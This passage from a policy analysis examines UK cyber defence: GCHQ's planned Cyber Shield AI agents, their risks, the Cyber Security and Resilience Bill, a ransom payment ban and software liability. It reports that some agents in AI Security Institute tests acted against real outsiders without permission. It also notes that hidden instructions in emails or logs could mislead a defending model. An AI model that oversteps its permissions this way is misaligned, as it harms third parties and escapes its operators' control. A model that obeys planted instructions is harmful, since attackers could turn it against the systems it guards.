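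Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, said in May 2026 that the system should be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The system may therefore not be ready until May 2031, more than two years after the latest date in the ransomware forecast. The plan is to start with government and critical infrastructure, so a few operators could have working agents by 2028. But the Treasury gave no deployment date, and the NCSC has admitted that the project "faces significant delivery challenges".

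The budget is also modest. Of the £60 million, £25 million is a challenge fund for British AI and security companies, which leaves £35 million for the rest of the first phase. By comparison, JLR spent about £196 million dealing with a single attack. The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026) says Cyber Shield aims to make such attacks dramatically less likely.

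Attackers have moved faster than the Cyber Shield programme. When the NCSC published its plans in July, it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks "across the complete intrusion lifecycle" in real systems, SecurityWeek reported. By late November it was reporting a marked rise in attacks that used AI agents, although people may still have directed parts of them. In the same four months, Cyber Shield gained a budget, but the government was still deciding the scope of a regulatory sandbox, which would let companies try new products under supervision.

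### What could go wrong when the agents act alone

The most common danger is a false alarm. Suppose staff at a hospital log in 20,000 times a day and an agent wrongly flags one log-in in 10,000. That is two mistakes a day, or 730 a year. If a real intruder gets in once a year, there will be 730 false alarms for each real intruder. This would be tolerable if the agent only asked for a second proof of identity, but dangerous if it disconnected a computer in an operating theatre.

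A gang could also make malicious traffic appear to come from the hospital's blood laboratory. The agent might then cut off the laboratory, causing some of the disruption the gang wants without any malware. Hidden instructions in an email or a log file might also mislead the model.

Agents that share information could spread a mistake across the country. In July 2024 a faulty routine update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and left British GP surgeries without access to patient records. Cyber Shield's design could limit such a failure if each organisation can test or refuse an update, but waiting for tests would also delay its protection.

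Red agents carry a further risk because their task is to attack. Some agents in the AI Security Institute's tests acted against real outsiders without permission. A red agent inside a power company would work close to live equipment, and a single unplanned command could stop some of it.

Operators could reduce these dangers by deciding in advance which actions an agent may take alone. Staff can easily undo a one-hour block on an outside web address, but they may not be able to undo a change to the program that controls a pump. Operators could therefore let an agent isolate an office laptop immediately but require it to ask a person before it acts on machinery or medical equipment. However, nobody may be there to answer at 3am, when the agent's speed is most useful.

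The Treasury has not said how far the agents will act without human oversight. The Cabinet Office says the NCSC and the AI Security Institute are studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The two bodies should finish that work before agents can act by themselves in a power station.

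### Whether the advantage stays with defenders

In the review, the NCSC wrote that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". It gave four reasons, each of which is true of only some organisations.

| What defenders can do, according to the NCSC | Where it is true | Where it is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Own or operate the systems | A bank that runs its own data centres | The smaller Polish heat plant, which relied on a network that the grid operator ran |
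| Monitor them | A company with security staff on duty all night | Most British businesses, since only 30% say they monitor users |
| Change them | Phones and browsers that update themselves | A hospital scanner that needs the manufacturer's approval for an update |
| Define acceptable behaviour | A turbine controller that should take commands from only two computers | An office where the attacker has logged in with a real password |

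The best evidence for the NCSC's view comes from defences that an attacker cannot easily copy. One example is the decoy files that exposed the wiper at the large Polish plant, because only someone who controls a network can fill it with decoys. Another is the automated defender that Alias Robotics tested, which could change the network's rules during an attack.

But these examples show what defenders can do if they prepare. A water company that owns its network but has nobody monitoring it has no practical advantage. The NCSC was also less optimistic in July, when it warned that AI could "increase the risk of advantage shifting towards the attacker", according to Expert Insights' *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate*. That warning was about the speed of attacks, so it is compatible with the November claim, which was about who controls the systems. The agency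 also said in November that defenders would need direction, investment and "disciplined adoption" to benefit.

The NCSC expects a gap to open between organisations that can use AI for defence and those that cannot. In May 2025 it saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to such tools by 2027. If the gap is wide, defenders as a whole could fare worse against attackers even while the best ones improve.

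In an invented example, attacks on infrastructure operators succeed 20% of the time before AI. AI defences cut this to 5% for the operators that adopt them, while attackers with AI raise it to 30% for the rest. If 30% of operators adopt the defences and attackers choose targets at random, the overall success rate rises to 22.5%. The average operator is safer than before only if adoption exceeds 40%. In practice, attackers tend to choose targets with weak defences, so the required share would be higher.

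The NCSC's claim is reasonable for well-run banks and technology companies, but too optimistic for the country as a whole over the next two years. One successful attack, or perhaps only an attempt, would fulfil the ransomware forecast, so it depends more on the weakest operators than on the average one. Giving critical infrastructure early access to Cyber Shield should help, but a supplier like the blood laboratory Synnovis could be as important as a hospital and still have to wait for access.

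### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The planned laws and policies are at very different stages. In the table, "before 2028" means by the end of 2027.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | In effect before 2028? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | In its final parliamentary stages | Probably in part |
| Ban on ransom payments | Planned | Possible, but the time is short |
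| Software makers' liability | Consultation promised for 2027 | Very unlikely |
| Cyber Resilience Pledge | Open to signatories since July | Yes, but voluntary |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Delayed in November | Its spending could be, but new duties need legislation |

The Bill would extend the 2018 security regulations, which mainly cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital services. It would add data centres, managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT) and critical suppliers (MLex, *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework*, 2026). A regulator could use it to bring a company like Synnovis under the regulations. It would not cover a carmaker like JLR, supermarkets or most of the public sector.

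Regulated organisations would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) notes that the NCSC would receive these reports alongside the regulators, and that they would cover significant security breaches even if no service had yet failed. This would help the agency learn of covert intrusions by states. It would do less for the first victim of a fast attack, because an attack as quick as GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on the Zero Energy range would be over before the first notification was due.

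When ministers introduced the Bill in November 2025, it allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for serious breaches, whichever is higher, and £10 million or 2% for lesser ones. Fines on this scale could change a utility's decision about old equipment. In the earlier invented example, a company gained about £1 million by postponing a replacement. A 5% chance of a £20 million fine would wipe out that gain. But the chance of a fine depends on how many inspectors the regulator has, and the House of Lords' National Resilience Committee urged ministers to give regulators enough resources.

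The committee also found the Bill's scope too limited and said that the government "appears complacent". The legislation had been in development for more than five years (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, told the committee that the government's plans did not match the severity of the threat. In a survey by the security company NCC Group, 51% of MPs said the country was failing to keep pace with cyber risks and 47% said it was unprepared for a major attack on infrastructure (Kelly, 2026, *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*). MPs have no special knowledge of infrastructure security, but their opinion matters because they vote on the rules.

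In October, peers defeated the government twice, calling for regular reviews of the legislation and for a register of foreign powers that threaten British cyber security. On 24 November, the Commons rejected one of the Lords' amendments, Amendment 108, by 260 votes to 98, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. Peers usually give way eventually, so the Bill will probably become law within months.

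Not all of the bill takes effect when it becomes law. Ministers have to settle many details in further regulations, and companies will need time to comply. Some reporting duties could start in 2027, but newly regulated suppliers may not face enforcement until 2028 or later.

The government has also been adding to the Bill. Woollacott's *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (2026) reports that in August it raised the possibility of a ban on buying from risky vendors. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October it tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, which will need further regulations and consultation. If those regulations made victims say whether investigators had looked for AI and what they found, outsiders would have a much better chance of judging the 2028 forecast, although regulations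 introduced in 2028 would miss much of the period it covers.

### Banning ransom payments

Ministers plan to ban public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure from paying ransoms. Government departments are already banned from doing so. Business Quarter's *Britain advances restrictions on ransomware payments* (2026) reports that ministers also plan to make medium-sized and large organisations report incidents, and to invest £90 million in smaller firms' cyber security. The Home Office consulted on the wider ban in early 2025, but Parliament has yet to pass it. The ban could be in force before 2028 if ministers find parliamentary time for it in 2027.

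The ban on ransom payments is supposed to make British infrastructure an unprofitable target. Suppose an attack costs a gang £20,000 and 30% of victims pay £500,000, so the average income is £150,000 per attack. If a ban cuts the share that pays to 3%, the average income falls to £15,000 and the attack loses money. But if AI agents reduce the gang's costs to £2,000, the attack is profitable again. AI could therefore weaken the ban just as it comes into force. Gangs may also attack before they find out what kind of organisation the victim is, and states that use ransomware to cause disruption don't need the money.

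North Carolina banned ransom payments by public bodies in 2021, and Florida did the same in 2022. Criminals have continued to attack public bodies in both states, but this is only weak evidence that the bans fail, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without them.

A ban on ransom payments would hurt victims with poor backups. A hospital that could have bought a working decryption key might instead spend weeks on paper records while patients waited. Ministers could allow exceptions where lives are at risk, but gangs would then have a reason to target hospitals. The argument for paying is weaker when an AI agent has run the attack badly, as in the JADEPUFFER case, where no key survived for the victim to buy.

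Wider reporting would be useful whether or not the ban worked. The NCSC hears of only a small fraction of ransomware attacks. Most of the victims it misses are probably small firms, which the planned reporting duty would not cover, but the duty should still reveal many more of the most damaging attacks.

### Voluntary promises and a delayed plan

The government launched the Cyber Resilience Pledge in early July 2026 and claimed more than 60 signatories. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* describes the pledge as voluntary. Britain has about 8,000 businesses with at least 250 employees, so even if all the signatories were among them, fewer than 1% had signed at the launch. The pledge can take effect immediately, but the companies most likely to sign are those that already take security seriously, so it is unlikely to reach the operators that worry Horne most.

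The National Cyber Action Plan is meant to set out how the government will defend the wider economy against criminals and hostile states. Officials had delayed it, and in mid-November Martin's sources expected it to be published that month. A plan can direct money and staff within months of publication, but only a law or a regulator can require a water company to replace a controller.

### The dispute over incentives

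Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, thinks the problem starts with technology companies. He wrote in 2025 that "we know how to build secure products and services", but that commercial incentives to adopt and maintain them "are not sufficient".

Buyers can rarely see how secure a product is. If a carefully written payroll program costs £100 and a carelessly written one costs £90, they will look the same in a demonstration, and the cheaper one will sell better. Customers also bear most of the harm from a flaw. Suppose the maker could spend £2 million to remove a flaw that has a 10% chance of costing its customers £50 million. The expected loss is £5 million, so the work is worth doing. But if contracts limit what the maker owes to £1 million in total, its own expected loss is only £100,000, and it saves money by leaving the flaw in place.

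Legal liability would make software makers take more of their customers' losses into account. In the October 2026 budget, the government promised to consult in 2027 on insecure technology and on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, calls this the first formal pledge by a British government to examine the question, though it took up one bullet point in a 166-page document. The Treasury had not said which department would lead the work, or whether the government would let victims sue, put duties on makers, or do both.

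If new duties took as long to introduce as the security rules for consumer devices, a consultation in 2027 would lead to them in about 2032. The government began consulting on the consumer device rules in 2019, and they took effect in April 2024.

Ministers have resisted some other rules. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called in early December for independent tests of AI models before their public release. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, opposed requiring such tests by law. According to Ingham, Reynolds argued that Britain could not stop AI development by legislating and might lose access to the most advanced technology if it imposed restrictions alone. Losing that access would seriously harm defenders, because Cyber Shield may well depend on American models. In June, MPs voted by 255 to 77 against requiring a strategy on reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie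 Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

Reynolds is probably right that a British testing law would do little to prevent the forecast attack. A gang could download an open-weight model from abroad, whatever the law required of companies that sell models in Britain. But that argument is a weak answer to Whitehouse, whose complaint concerns routers, controllers and business software. Britain would not be alone in regulating these products. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most digital products sold in the EU to meet security standards, and many of these makers sell the same products in Britain.

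Other objections to liability are stronger. It could fall on volunteers who write free software, or put small companies out of business unless the law exempts them. Courts would also have to divide the blame when a maker had published a patch that the customer never installed. New duties can also make old products less safe by leading makers to stop supporting them. Danfoss cited such duties when it ended support for its old refrigeration controllers.

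A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. Since April 2024, makers of consumer gadgets sold in Britain have been banned from giving every unit the same default password. Extending that ban to industrial equipment would deal with a weakness that attackers used in both Poland and France, and a court could easily decide who was at fault. Even then, controllers already installed would keep their old passwords until somebody changed them.
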